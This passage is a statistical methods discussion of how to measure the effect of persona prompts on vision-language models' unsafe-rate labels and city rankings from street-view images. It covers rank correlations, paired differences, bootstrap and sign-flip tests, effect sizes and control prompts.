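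Ties in the neutral ranking can't explain most of LLaVA's instability either. If a persona separated all the tied cities and kept the rest in perfect order, ρ would still be about 0.96 or 0.97. The White/Caucasian persona had a ρ of 0.91 against a neutral ranking with much the same ties, while the Native American persona had a ρ of 0.54.

A more likely problem is that a few labels can change the rankings substantially. The 21 tied cities share rank 11, and a single Unsafe label would move one of them to rank 21 or higher, a change of at least ten places. That label could come from the persona or from chance, and chance has contributed a lot in other studies. When Pokharel and colleagues ran two small language models twice on the same households, each model's two rankings correlated at only 0.03 to 0.48, although each run compared only a sample of the household pairs.

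The table also has no confidence intervals, which would show how much each value might change with a different set of cities, so we can't tell from the table alone whether two values really differ.

### Different changes with the same ρ

In the six-city example, three swaps between neighbours gave a ρ of 0.83. Another prompt could give the same value by leaving A, B and C in place, moving F, the most unsafe city, from sixth place to fourth, and moving D and E to fifth and sixth. Σd² is then 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so ρ is again 0.83. The first prompt moved every city by one place, whereas the second left half the cities where they were but still replaced F with E as the most unsafe city.

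With more cities, a single one can move much further while ρ stays high. If one of 56 cities falls 41 places and each city it passes moves up by one, ρ is still 0.94, which is Qwen's average in the table, even though the ranking has changed completely for a planner in that city. If all 56 cities swap places with a neighbour in the ranking, ρ is 0.998, compared with 0.83 for the same change among six. A value of ρ therefore means little unless the number of cities is reported with it.

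The simplest remedy is to report the largest rank shift, with the name of the city and its rate under both prompts. The two rates show whether the shift came from a large change in rate or from a small change that moved the city past many others with similar rates. A city with five images, such as Amsterdam, may have the largest shift because changing one label moves its rate by 20 percentage points.

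### Kendall's τ

Kendall's τ (tau) looks at pairs of cities. A pair is concordant if both prompts put the same city ahead and discordant if they disagree. Without ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ (all pairs).

The share of pairs that the new prompt reverses is then (1 − τ)/2, which makes τ easier to explain than ρ. Six cities form 15 pairs. The three neighbour swaps reverse three of them, so τ is 0.60. F's move from sixth place to fourth reverses only two, so τ is 0.73, although ρ was the same in both cases. They differ because ρ squares the distances, which gives long moves more weight relative to short ones. For the same data, τ tends to be lower than ρ, as it is here, so a τ of 0.7 from one study shouldn't be compared directly with a ρ of 0.9 from another.

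Ties also need care here. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, gives two versions of τ. τ-a divides by the total number of pairs, while τ-b divides by √[(n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂)], where n₀ is the total number of pairs and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two rankings. For the example with five cities at zero, τ-a is -0.07 and τ-b is -0.20. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) uses the τ-a formula to measure how consistently different prompt templates rank methods of generating text. τ-a is suitable when scores rarely coincide, but it would be a poor choice for LLaVA's cities. At least 210 of the 1,540 pairs in LLaVA's neutral ranking are tied, so the ranking would get a τ-a of at most 0.86 even when compared with itself.

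Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) evaluated language models for public administration in *MÖVE*, a German benchmark. They had 15 of the models summarise 850 EU legal documents under three prompts: a generic instruction, the benchmark's usual prompt with a role and some context, and a detailed prompt that asked for four specific sections. The three rankings by overall score had a moderate average τ of 0.68, so two prompts ordered about one pair of models in six differently. Individual models moved by up to seven places, and by up to ten on one of the component scores.

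Those large moves in rank came from small changes in score. The median model's overall score differed by 0.034 between its best and worst prompts, while the best and worst models differed by 0.242. Many models in the middle of the table had almost the same score, so a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move one past several others. The strong group and the weak group stayed apart under all three prompts. Cities with nearly equal unsafe rates would presumably change ranks in the same way, and a league table that ranks them separately suggests a precision the rates don't have.

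### Comparing many prompts at once

Twelve prompts produce 66 pairs of rankings. The persona table covers the 11 pairs that include the neutral prompt and leaves out the 55 that compare two personas. Two personas' rankings can each be close to the neutral ranking but further from each other. If both correlate with neutral at 0.90, the correlation between them could in principle be as low as 0.62.

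Kendall's W, also called the coefficient of concordance, summarises all the rankings together. For m prompts and n cities, add up each city's ranks across the prompts. If the prompts agree, some cities will have very high totals and others very low ones, and if they don't, the totals will all be similar. With S as the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their average,

W = 12S ÷ (m²(n³ − n)).

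For the three prompts in the six-city table, the totals are 4, 5, 10, 11, 16 and 17, S is 145.5 and W is 0.92. Ties make W too low unless the denominator is changed to m²(n³ − n) − mΣ(t³ − t), where t is the number of cities in a tied group and the sum covers every such group in every ranking. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) applies this correction to people's rankings of translations.

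Without ties, W is tied directly to the average ρ over all pairs of prompts:

average ρ = (mW − 1) ÷ (m − 1).

This gives 0.89 for the example, which is the average of 1, 0.83 and 0.83. It also shows that W is about 1/m for unrelated rankings, because their average ρ is about 0. That is 0.5 for two prompts and 0.08 for twelve. For two prompts, a W of 0 means that one order is the exact reverse of the other, although *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) describes a W of 0 as "essentially random".

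The safest way to find out what values of W chance would produce is to shuffle the rankings many times and recompute W each time. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) used this method on twenty language models in *GYROval*. They asked the models to choose between two defensible courses of action, and ranked each model by how often it chose the option that reflected a particular cultural value. The ranking was stable across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even where scores moved by more than 20% of the scale.

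Didenko and colleagues also report a less reassuring result from Trhlik and colleagues, who ranked nine language models by the emotions and personality traits in their writing across five contexts. W averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.90 depending on the trait. With five contexts, a W of 0.66 corresponds to an average ρ of only about 0.58, and a W of 0.36 corresponds to about 0.20.

Because W is an average over all the prompts, it can be high even when one prompt produces a different ranking. If eleven prompts give identical rankings and the twelfth gives one that is uncorrelated with theirs, W is still 0.85. A study with personas should therefore also report the individual correlations, as Beneduce and colleagues did, since the exception may be the most interesting finding.

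### The top of the list

Many readers of a ranking care only about one end of it. A city government with money for ten districts needs to know whether another prompt would produce the same ten. Top-k overlap measures this as the number of places that appear in the top k under both prompts, divided by k. Two unrelated rankings of n places have an average overlap of k/n, so two top tens out of 56 cities would share about 18% of their cities by chance.

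Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, show how far this measure can diverge from ρ. They ranked twenty prompts by how accurately three small language models answered test questions with them, using each of five random samples of questions. With 200 mathematics questions per sample, the rankings for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had an average ρ of 0.91. Yet only two of the ten pairs of samples agreed on the best prompt, and three different prompts came first. The top three were more stable, with an average overlap of 77%.

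A high ρ doesn't guarantee that the same prompt will rank first in every sample. When Du and colleagues increased the number of mathematics questions from 100 to 200 for the Mistral model, the average ρ rose from 0.81 to 0.88, but the number of sample pairs that agreed on the best prompt fell from six in ten to two. Five samples are too few to read much into that fall. Du and colleagues explain that poor prompts were easy to identify every time, while the good ones were so close together that small changes in the sample reordered them.

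Dalerci and colleagues found something similar when they kept the prompt fixed and removed their own datasets from the benchmark. The old and new rankings of 39 models on summarisation had a ρ of 0.91, but 12 models moved by at least five places and only seven of the top ten stayed in the top ten. The upper two thirds of the table moved more than the bottom, whereas in the same researchers' test of prompts the middle moved most. In these cases, ranks seem to change where scores are close together, which can be anywhere in the list.

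Under the neutral prompt, at least 21 of LLaVA's cities tie for safest, so there is no single list of the ten safest, and any ten that a program returns will depend on how it breaks the tie. The ten most unsafe cities may be better defined. The analyst should check for ties at the cut-off before calculating any overlap, and should choose the list length k to suit the decision, since two rankings will usually agree for some k.

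If the overlap is low, the analyst can still publish two lists, one of cities that reach the top ten under every prompt and one of cities that reach it under only some. The first list may be short, but a planner could act on it without relying on one wording.

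## Measuring the difference from the neutral prompt

A persona that adds 20 points to every city's unsafe rate leaves ρ, τ, W and the top ten exactly as they were. To measure that change in level, subtract each city's rate under the neutral prompt from its rate under the persona prompt. For a prompt p and a city c,

Δ(p, c) = unsafe rate(p, c) − unsafe rate(neutral, c).

The result is in percentage points and is positive when the prompt produces more Unsafe labels. The average over all N cities summarises the prompt:

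Δ(p) = Σ Δ(p, c) ÷ N.

Every city counts equally in this city-macro average. Pooling the images and computing one rate per prompt would instead make every image count equally. The two averages can differ widely when cities have different numbers of images, as in this invented example.

| City | Images | Unsafe, neutral | Unsafe, persona | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 12 (20%) | 15 (25%) | +5 |
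| B | 30 | 6 (20%) | 9 (30%) | +10 |
| C | 5 | 0 (0%) | 2 (40%) | +40 |
| City-macro average | – | 13.3% | 31.7% | +18.3 |
| Pooled | 95 | 18 (18.9%) | 26 (27.4%) | +8.4 |

Two images in city C account for 13.3 of the 18.3 points. The two averages can even have opposite signs. If the persona removed three Unsafe labels in city A and added one in city C, the city-macro average would be +5 points and the pooled difference would be −2.1 points.

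The city-macro average suits a ranking, where each city is one entry, while the pooled difference suits a route planner, which uses images one at a time. A study should state which one it reports. A large gap between the two suggests that small cities account for much of the result.

### Why both prompts need the same images

A city's unsafe rate depends on both the prompt and the streets sampled. If the neutral and persona prompts used different photographs, Δ would combine both effects. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to two students who sit different years' exams, where the one with the higher mark may have had the easier exam.

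With the same images under both prompts, a run-down street raises both rates, and most of its influence disappears in the subtraction. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for two models that answer the same n questions, and it works equally well for two prompts:

variance of the average difference = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] ÷ n.

A and B are an image's scores under the two prompts, here 1 for Unsafe and 0 for Safe. The covariance is positive if the prompts tend to label the same streets Unsafe, and a larger covariance makes the variance of the difference smaller. Without pairing, there is no covariance term.

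Suppose a model labels 10 of a city's 50 images Unsafe under the neutral prompt and 15 under a persona prompt, a difference of 10 percentage points. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error) would be about 9 points if each prompt were used on a different set of 50 images. It would be about 5 points if both prompts were used on the same images and six labels changed to Unsafe while one changed to Safe.

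Averaging over repeated runs reduces the randomness in the model's own answers, which pairing doesn't remove. Wang estimates that on a programming test with 164 problems, two models' scores must differ by 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging for the difference to be statistically significant.

### A bootstrap interval for the average

Beneduce and colleagues analyze the 56 city differences with a bootstrap interval, a sign-flip test and an effect size. Six invented differences can illustrate all three methods: −2, +2, +4, +6, +8 and +12 points, which average +5.

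The bootstrap shows how much the average depends on which cities are in the study:

1. Draw as many cities as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some cities appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Average their differences.
3. Repeat this many times (10,000 in the street-view study) and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

Six cities allow only 46,656 ordered draws, so one can work out the exact answer. The interval runs from +1.3 to +8.7 points.

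Drawing whole cities keeps each city's images together. Streets in the same city resemble each other, so 60 images of New York carry less information about cities in general than 60 images from 60 cities. Miller shows that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled once the calculation accounted for the grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle to prompts by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases.

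Zhao and colleagues resample images instead, keeping each image's answers to all prompts together. That fits their study, which averages over 3,000 images without grouping them by city. For a city-macro average, resampling cities is better if the conclusion is meant to extend to other cities. The interval then applies only to cities similar to those in the study, because the 56 cities in Place Pulse are not a random sample of the world's cities.

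### The sign-flip test

The null hypothesis of the sign-flip test is that the two prompts are interchangeable within each city. If so, swapping the labels "neutral" and "persona" in any city changes only the sign of its difference, so the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. *Permutation tests for experimental data* notes that statisticians often attribute this idea to Ronald Fisher.

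The test keeps the size of each difference and gives it a random sign. Six cities have 2⁶ = 64 possible sign patterns. The average is at least as far from zero as the observed +5 when the differences add up to at least 30 or at most −30. They add up to 34 if all are positive and to 30 if only one of the two 2-point differences is negative, which gives three patterns. Reversing all the signs gives three more, so p = 6/64 ≈ 0.09.

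This p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05, although the bootstrap interval excluded zero. Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow when there are only a few cities. Beneduce and colleagues sensibly call a difference significant only if it passes both tests. With their 56 cities, requiring both made no difference, because the two tests gave the same result in all 44 comparisons with neutral.

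For 56 cities there are about 72 quadrillion sign patterns, so the researchers drew 10,000 at random and computed

p = (1 + number of random averages at least as far from zero as the observed one) ÷ 10,001.

The added 1 counts the observed pattern itself. It also means that p can never be zero.

The test flips the sign of each city's difference independently, which isn't always valid. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* warns that the test produces too many false positives when the differences come from overlapping data. Cities don't share photographs, so this problem doesn't arise here. However, all 56 differences depend on the same sentence about an elderly person. Another sentence with the same meaning might shift every city's difference in the same direction, and flipping signs can't detect that. A p-value below 0.001 is therefore evidence only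 about the two exact wordings compared.

Skewed differences are less of a worry. LLaVA's differences are skewed because its neutral rates are so close to zero that they can hardly fall, while some cities' rates rise a lot. In simulations with skewed but independent errors, *Multi-level block permutation* found that sign flipping was generally conservative, meaning it produced fewer false positives than the threshold allows.

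### The paired effect size

The paired effect size, d_z, is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The z stands for the difference between the two measurements, as *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* explains. Across the six cities, the average difference is 5 and the standard deviation of the differences is 4.86, so d_z = 5 ÷ 4.86 = 1.03.

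By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so this effect is large but not significant. A large effect can still be non-significant because significance also depends on the number of cities. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* gives the relation d_z = t ÷ √n, where t is the paired t-test statistic. Adding more cities of the same kind increases t but leaves d_z about the same.

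d_z measures how uniformly the cities move. If the differences are normally distributed, a d_z of 0.65 means that about 74% of cities move in the direction of the average, and a d_z of 1.03 means that about 85% do. In the example, five of the six cities move in that direction. The middle-aged persona raises Gemini's average rate by 6.60 points with a d_z of 1.03, and the Native American persona raises GPT-5.1's by 6.35 points with a d_z of 0.65. The average shifts are nearly equal, but GPT-5.1's shift varies more from city to city.

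A uniform shift of half a point could have a very large d_z and no practical importance, so d_z can't replace Δ. The size of d_z also depends on the study design. More images per city or more runs would reduce the chance variation in each city's difference, which would raise d_z even if the prompt's effect stayed the same.

### How far the personas moved the unsafe rate

The table gives the average difference from the neutral prompt that Beneduce and colleagues found for each persona, in percentage points, with the 95% bootstrap interval in brackets.

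| Persona | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5.1 | LLaVA 1.6 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | +0.93 [−0.51, 2.35] | +1.83 [0.42, 3.26] | +5.81 [4.39, 7.39] | +3.45 [2.32, 4.75] |
| Female | +8.50 [6.73, 10.37] | +18.47 [16.02, 20.98] | +27.88 [24.88, 31.06] | +7.14 [5.11, 9.45] |
| Young | +3.92 [2.75, 5.08] | +18.26 [15.71, 20.84] | +10.83 [8.63, 13.27] | +16.13 [12.88, 19.70] |
| Middle-aged | +3.09 [1.68, 4.45] | +6.60 [5.01, 8.35] | +5.69 [4.03, 7.51] | +5.14 [3.54, 6.99] |
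| Elderly | +10.96 [9.31, 12.65] | +18.14 [15.47, 20.93] | +22.65 [19.99, 25.46] | +3.45 [2.36, 4.73] |
| White/Caucasian | +0.03 [−1.56, 1.75] | −2.34 [−4.38, −0.08] | +2.54 [0.28, 5.13] | +1.32 [0.45, 2.35] |
| Asian/Pacific Islander | +5.50 [3.03, 8.17] | +0.63 [−1.16, 2.39] | +3.97 [1.86, 6.45] | +4.87 [3.22, 6.95] |
| Hispanic/Latino | +7.58 [5.49, 9.79] | −0.36 [−1.90, 1.20] | +4.79 [3.08, 6.83] | +7.73 [5.59, 10.41] |
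| Middle Eastern/North African | +3.30 [1.53, 5.13] | −1.28 [−3.15, 0.69] | +1.04 [−0.31, 2.54] | +10.00 [7.50, 13.06] |
| Black/African American | +22.38 [18.88, 25.82] | −2.15 [−3.65, −0.62] | +10.41 [7.89, 13.25] | +21.65 [17.99, 25.63] |
| Native American | +18.77 [15.59, 22.22] | +17.11 [14.57, 19.70] | +6.35 [3.91, 8.95] | +38.00 [33.36, 42.89] |

The female persona raised the unsafe rate in all four models. For GPT-5.1, the rate rose from 18.7% to 46.5%. Part of that rise may come from the instruction to play a role, since the male persona also raised GPT-5.1's rate, by 5.81 points. Comparing the two personas directly avoids this problem. The unsafe rate was higher with the female persona than with the male persona by 22.1 points for GPT-5.1, 16.6 for Gemini, 7.6 for Qwen and 3.7 for LLaVA.

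The Native American persona also raised the rate in every model, but the increase ranged from 6 to 38 points. The Black/African American persona raised it in three models and slightly lowered it in Gemini, which an average over the four models would not show.

The models do not rank the three ages consistently. The elderly persona had the highest rate in Qwen and GPT-5.1, the young persona had the highest in LLaVA, and the two had nearly equal rates in Gemini. All twelve differences between the age personas and the neutral prompt are positive and significant, so a report that gave only p-values would greatly overstate how much the models agree.

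Beneduce and colleagues also tested larger versions of LLaVA 1.6, with 13 and 34 billion parameters. Compared with the neutral prompt, the female persona raised the unsafe rate by 7.1 points in the smallest version and 31.0 points in the 13B version, but lowered it by 2.6 points in the 34B version. In all three, the female rate was still between 3 and 8 points above the male rate. Every gender and age persona had a lower unsafe rate than the neutral prompt in the 34B version. The researchers conclude that the directions of the biases are stable across sizes. This holds for the comparisons between personas that they cite, but not for the differences from neutral.

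In the other experiment, the prompt specified race or ethnicity, gender and age together. LLaVA 7B labelled 43.9% of images Unsafe when prompted as a Native American person, but only between 1.1% and 3.2% when the prompt also gave a gender and an age. The first figure is a city-macro average and the others pool the images, but the drop is far too large to be explained by the difference in averaging. Each combined prompt ran only once per model. Even so, the largest difference in the table doesn't extend to every prompt that mentions a Native American person.

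### Scores and free text

When the model gives scores from 0 to 100, the plain difference in points still works for one model and one question. Comparisons across questions are harder, because a model may spread its wealth scores from 10 to 90 and keep nearly all its safety scores between 60 and 80. Zhao and colleagues therefore divide by the spread of the neutral scores:

standardised shift = average over images of (score under p − neutral score) ÷ standard deviation of the neutral scores across images.

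The standardised shift is the mean change in score divided by the standard deviation of the neutral scores. If that standard deviation is 15 and a prompt raises scores by 3 points on average, the shift is 0.2. By contrast, d_z divides the mean change by the standard deviation of the differences. If nearly every image rose by almost exactly 3 points, d_z would be very large, but the standardised shift would still be 0.2. When a model gives almost every street the same neutral score, the standardised shift is inflated because its denominator is tiny.

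Zhao and colleagues compared a prompt without an observer with seven that told the model to answer as a person from a given world region. The prompt for Europe and Northern America moved the scores least, by 0.194 to 0.285 standard deviations depending on the model, and the one for Sub-Saharan Africa moved them most, by 0.354 to 0.506. Among the six qualities, scores for wealth shifted most, by 0.141 to 0.215, then safety, by 0.134 to 0.193. The regional and quality figures can't both be plain averages of the same shifts, because the smallest regional value in one model (0.285) exceeds the largest value for any quality (0.215). It is therefore safer not to compare regional figures with quality figures.

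Free-text descriptions have no score to subtract. An embedding model can turn each description into a list of numbers, or vector, such that texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between the neutral description and another description of the same image is

embedding distance = 1 − cos(neutral vector, other vector).

The cosine distance between two vectors is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8, so the distance is 0.2. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, descriptions written from the perspective of Europe and Northern America had an average distance of 0.134 from the neutral ones, compared with 0.174 for the other regions.

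The distance has no direction, so it doesn't show whether a description became more or less favourable. Because it is also never negative, random changes in wording add to the average distance, whereas random changes in Δ tend to cancel when averaged over images. A value of 0.134 could therefore include a good deal of ordinary rephrasing. Finding out how much would require measuring the distance between two neutral descriptions of the same image.

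### Agreement and its upper limit

The simplest measure for labels is agreement with neutral, the share of images that keep the label they had under the neutral prompt. Every changed label lowers agreement, whereas changes in opposite directions cancel in Δ. The reshuffling prompt in the first example of three cities changed 36 of 60 labels, so its agreement was 40% although Δ was zero in every city.

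The two measures are closely linked. In a city with n images, let u be the number of labels that change from Safe to Unsafe and v the number that change from Unsafe to Safe. Then

Δ = 100 × (u − v) ÷ n, and agreement = 100 − 100 × (u + v) ÷ n.

Since u and v can't be negative, u + v is at least as large as the absolute value of u − v. Therefore

agreement ≤ 100 − |Δ|.

The limit also holds for the city-macro averages, as long as both measures use the same images and runs. If a persona raises the unsafe rate by 20 points, its answers can match the neutral prompt's on at most 80% of images. They match on exactly 80% only if every changed answer goes from safe to unsafe.

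Agreement also has a lower limit. If the unsafe rates under the two prompts are a and b percent, at most a + b percent of the labels can differ, which happens when no image is labeled Unsafe under both prompts. LLaVA's unsafe rate is 5.5% under the neutral prompt and 8.9% under the elderly prompt, so agreement must be at least 85.6%. When a model labels nearly every image Safe, high agreement is therefore weak evidence that it labels the same images Unsafe under both prompts.

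Beneduce and colleagues report agreement of 74% to 94% for the female persona, depending on the model, and at least 63% for the race and ethnicity personas. Both minimums are slightly too high to be consistent with their detailed results. GPT-5.1's shift of +27.88 for the female persona means its agreement can be at most 72.1%, and LLaVA's shift of +38.00 for the Native American persona means its agreement can be at most 62.0%.

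The paper's section on agreement gives somewhat smaller shifts than the appendix, up to about 26 points for the female persona and 37 for the Native American one. These shifts imply agreement limits of 74% and 63%, so the reported agreement figures fit them but conflict with the shifts in the appendix. The two sets of shifts may come from different baseline runs or different treatment of unusable answers. The discrepancy of one or two points doesn't affect the main findings, but it is a reason not to combine figures from the two places.

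Rearranging the formulas for a positive Δ gives the share of images that changed from Unsafe to Safe:

share changed against the trend = (100 − agreement − Δ) ÷ 2.

When agreement is 74% and the shift is 26 points, that share is zero, or at most half a percent allowing for rounding. The same is true at 63% and 37 points. In these cases the persona added Unsafe labels and removed almost none, as a lower cut-off for calling a street unsafe would. The researchers also describe the persona effect as largely a shift in the model's criterion.

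### What the average hides

Large changes can cancel out in the average, as they did under the reversing prompt in the first example. In this invented case, the order of the cities doesn't change either.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| New prompt | 28% | 34% | 36% | 44% | 46% | 52% | 40% |
| Difference | +18 | +14 | +6 | −6 | −14 | −18 | 0 |
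| Mean of the two rates | 19% | 27% | 33% | 47% | 53% | 61% | 40% |

Here the gap between A and F has shrunk from 60 points to 24, even though ρ is 1 and both Δ and d_z are 0, the same values that perfect stability would give. A city government that acts wherever the rate exceeds 30% would act in three cities under the neutral prompt and in five under the new one.

Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, proposed a plot for comparing medical instruments that also makes this change easy to see. Each city is a point, with the mean of its two rates on the horizontal axis and the difference between them on the vertical. If the prompt shifts all cities equally, the points form a level band. In the example, they fall steadily from left to right because the new prompt moves the highest and lowest rates towards the middle.

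Bland and Altman add two horizontal lines, the limits of agreement, at the average difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should lie between these lines. Their example compares two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The readings had a correlation of 0.94 and an average difference of only −2.1 litres per minute, but the limits were −80 and +76, which Bland and Altman considered unacceptable for clinical use.

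One can estimate the limits for the personas from the published table, because Δ divided by d_z is the standard deviation. For GPT-5.1 and the female persona, the standard deviation is 27.88 ÷ 2.31, or about 12 points. The limits are about +4 and +52, while the bootstrap interval for the average runs from +25 to +31. For the same model's Native American persona, the limits are about −13 and +26, so a planner in one city can't assume that the average of +6.35 applies there, or even that the rate went up.

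A later paper by Bland and Altman, *Comparing methods of measurement* (1995), shows why putting the neutral rate on the horizontal axis is misleading. If a city's neutral rate is too high by chance, its point moves right and also down, because the difference subtracts that rate. If the two sets of rates have the same standard deviation and a Pearson correlation of r, the difference and the neutral rate will have a correlation of −√[(1 − r) ÷ 2], even if the prompt affects cities with high and low rates alike. For r = 0.9, that is −0.22.

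Percentages near 0 or 100 limit how large the difference can be, which creates a pattern in the results. A city whose two percentages average 5% can't have a difference of more than 10 points. The 21 or more cities where LLaVA gave no Unsafe labels under the neutral prompt all lie on one rising line, because their difference is always twice their mean. An analyst could easily mistake that line for a trend. Odds ratios are one way to account for this limit.

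Drawing larger points for cities with more images also helps. Chance affects these cities' rates less, so a distant point is much more surprising if it is large. Beneduce and colleagues repeated their accuracy analysis on the 40 cities with at least 15 images. The same restriction would show whether a persona's average difference depends on the cities with the fewest images.

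## Whether the neutral prompt is neutral

Δ measures how far a persona prompt moves a model's answers from those it gives under the neutral prompt. Interpreting that distance depends on what the neutral answers represent. A natural assumption is that they represent an average observer, and the unsafe rates that Beneduce and colleagues found for the three ages provide a simple test of that assumption. The table includes the two larger versions of LLaVA 1.6.

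| Model | Neutral | Young | Middle-aged | Elderly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.7% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 24.9% | 43.1% | 31.5% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 18.7% | 29.5% | 24.4% | 41.3% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 5.5% | 21.6% | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 39.2% | 63.2% | 28.4% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 14.9% | 13.6% | 11.0% | 11.7% |

In the four main models, the neutral rate is lower than the rates for young, middle-aged and elderly personas. A weighted average can't be lower than every number in it, so the neutral answers aren't a weighted average over the three ages. The rates for both gender personas are also higher than the neutral rate in these models, though Qwen's male rate is only barely higher.

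The neutral answers could still resemble a majority vote of the three personas. If the young, middle-aged and elderly personas each labelled just one street Unsafe, and each a different street, no street would get more than one Unsafe vote, so the majority label would be Safe for every street. Comparing the neutral labels with the majority vote on each image would show how closely they match.

The larger LLaVA models don't follow the same pattern. The neutral prompt's rate is higher than the rates for all three age personas in the 34B version but falls within their range in the 13B version, so how the neutral prompt ranks against the personas depends on the model.

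### Separating the person from the role

Since the elderly prompt adds a role and a request as well as an age, its Δ is the sum of two differences:

Δ(elderly) = [rate(elderly) − rate(unspecified person)] + [rate(unspecified person) − rate(neutral)].

The first bracket is the effect of the described identity, and the second is the effect of role-play and its extra sentences. To measure them separately, a researcher needs a control prompt that has the same structure as the elderly prompt but mentions no age: "Assume the role of a person", followed by "Consider how a person would perceive the area." Two runs on the 1,530 images would require 3,060 answers per model.

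The next table shows how three possible results of this control would change the interpretation of GPT-5.1's age effects. The control rates are invented, but the neutral rate of 18.7% and the rates for the three ages come from the study.

| Rate under the control | Effect of role-play | Effect of "young" | Effect of "middle-aged" | Effect of "elderly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.7% | 0 | +10.8 | +5.7 | +22.6 |
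| 24.4% | +5.7 | +5.1 | 0 | +16.9 |
| 35.0% | +16.3 | −5.5 | −10.6 | +6.3 |

If the control rate matched the neutral prompt's 18.7%, role-play itself would have no effect and every named age would make the model more cautious. At 24.4%, the whole Δ for "middle-aged" would come from playing a role. At 35%, the model would be more cautious as an unspecified person than as a young or middle-aged one, and two of the three age effects would change sign. Below 18.7%, role-play would lower the rate and Δ would understate the effect of every age. The difference between "elderly" and "young" is 11.8 points in all these cases.

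The existing results only hint at what the control would show. GPT-5.1's shifts for the male and middle-aged personas are almost equal, at 5.81 and 5.69 points, which would be expected if role-play alone added just under six points and neither identity had an effect. But the White/Caucasian and Middle Eastern/North African personas raised the rate by only 2.54 and 1.04 points. Either those identities partly cancel the role-play effect, or the slightly different wording of the race and ethnicity prompts weakens it.

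Text-only research has used such a control. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) assigned 162 personas with the sentence "You are a" followed by the persona, and used paraphrases of "helpful assistant" as control personas in the same sentence, which keeps the structure constant. However, "helpful assistant" is still a role and doesn't describe someone walking down a street, so "a person" seems a better match for the street views.

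*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) raises an objection to controls of this kind. Its placebo condition removed both a detailed personality profile and the instruction to enact it, because "an instruction to enact an unspecified profile is not well defined". This reasoning is convincing for a profile made up of questionnaire scores, since without the scores there is nothing to enact. A model can enact "a person", but it may fill in the missing details with a default person. The control would then measure role-play plus that default, and it would be no more neutral than the original prompt. Using several versions, such as "a person", "an adult" and "a passer-by", would show how much the result depends on the noun.

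A fuller design also varies the identity without the role:

| | No role assigned | Role assigned |
|---|---|---|
| No age | The neutral prompt | "Assume the role of a person" |
| Elderly | "from the perspective of an elderly person" | The elderly prompt |

If "elderly" adds the same number of points in both columns, the effects of the word and of the instruction to play the part are additive. If it adds much more in the right-hand column, the word's effect depends on whether the model is told to play the part, so a single number can't describe the effect of age.

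The elderly prompt would still imply that age matters, because it tells the model to consider how someone of that age would see the area. A model might respond by generating a reason why it does. This could be tested with an irrelevant attribute, for example "Assume the role of a left-handed person", followed by an instruction to consider how someone of that handedness would perceive the area. If this prompt raised the unsafe rate by five points, five points of any other persona's Δ would be weak evidence about that persona.

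### Adding a gender and an age to the same persona

The combined prompts in the street-view study show how much the results depend on what else the description contains. Beneduce and colleagues combined six races or ethnicities, two genders and three ages into 36 personas. The table compares prompts that name only one attribute with combined prompts that include that attribute.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5.1 | LLaVA 1.6 7B |
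|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22.7% | 24.9% | 18.7% | 5.5% |
| Native American | 40.3% | 42.6% | 25.1% | 43.9% |
| Native American, with gender and age | 29.2–41.1% | 35.8–46.3% | 25.4–36.7% | 1.1–3.2% |
| Female | 31.2% | 43.3% | 46.5% | 12.6% |
| Female, with race and age | 22.4–43.0% | 25.6–46.3% | 28.2–38.4% | 0.6–3.5% |

The longer description took LLaVA's Native American persona from far above the neutral rate to below it.

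The likely cause of this result is the wording of the combined prompts, which the paper doesn't print, or LLaVA's reaction to a longer description. The combined prompts ran only once, but the standard deviation between runs was at most 4.4 points for LLaVA's gender and age personas, far too small to explain a fall of 40 points. The combined rates also pool all images, but that doesn't explain why they are below neutral. All four models labelled about 85 of the 1,530 images Unsafe under the neutral prompt, so LLaVA's pooled neutral rate must be at least 5.6%, and the highest of its 36 combined rates is 3.7%.

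The other models changed less. For Gemini and Qwen, the rate for "Native American" alone is within the range of rates for the combined prompts. GPT-5.1's rate is just below that range, so adding a gender and an age made the model slightly more cautious.

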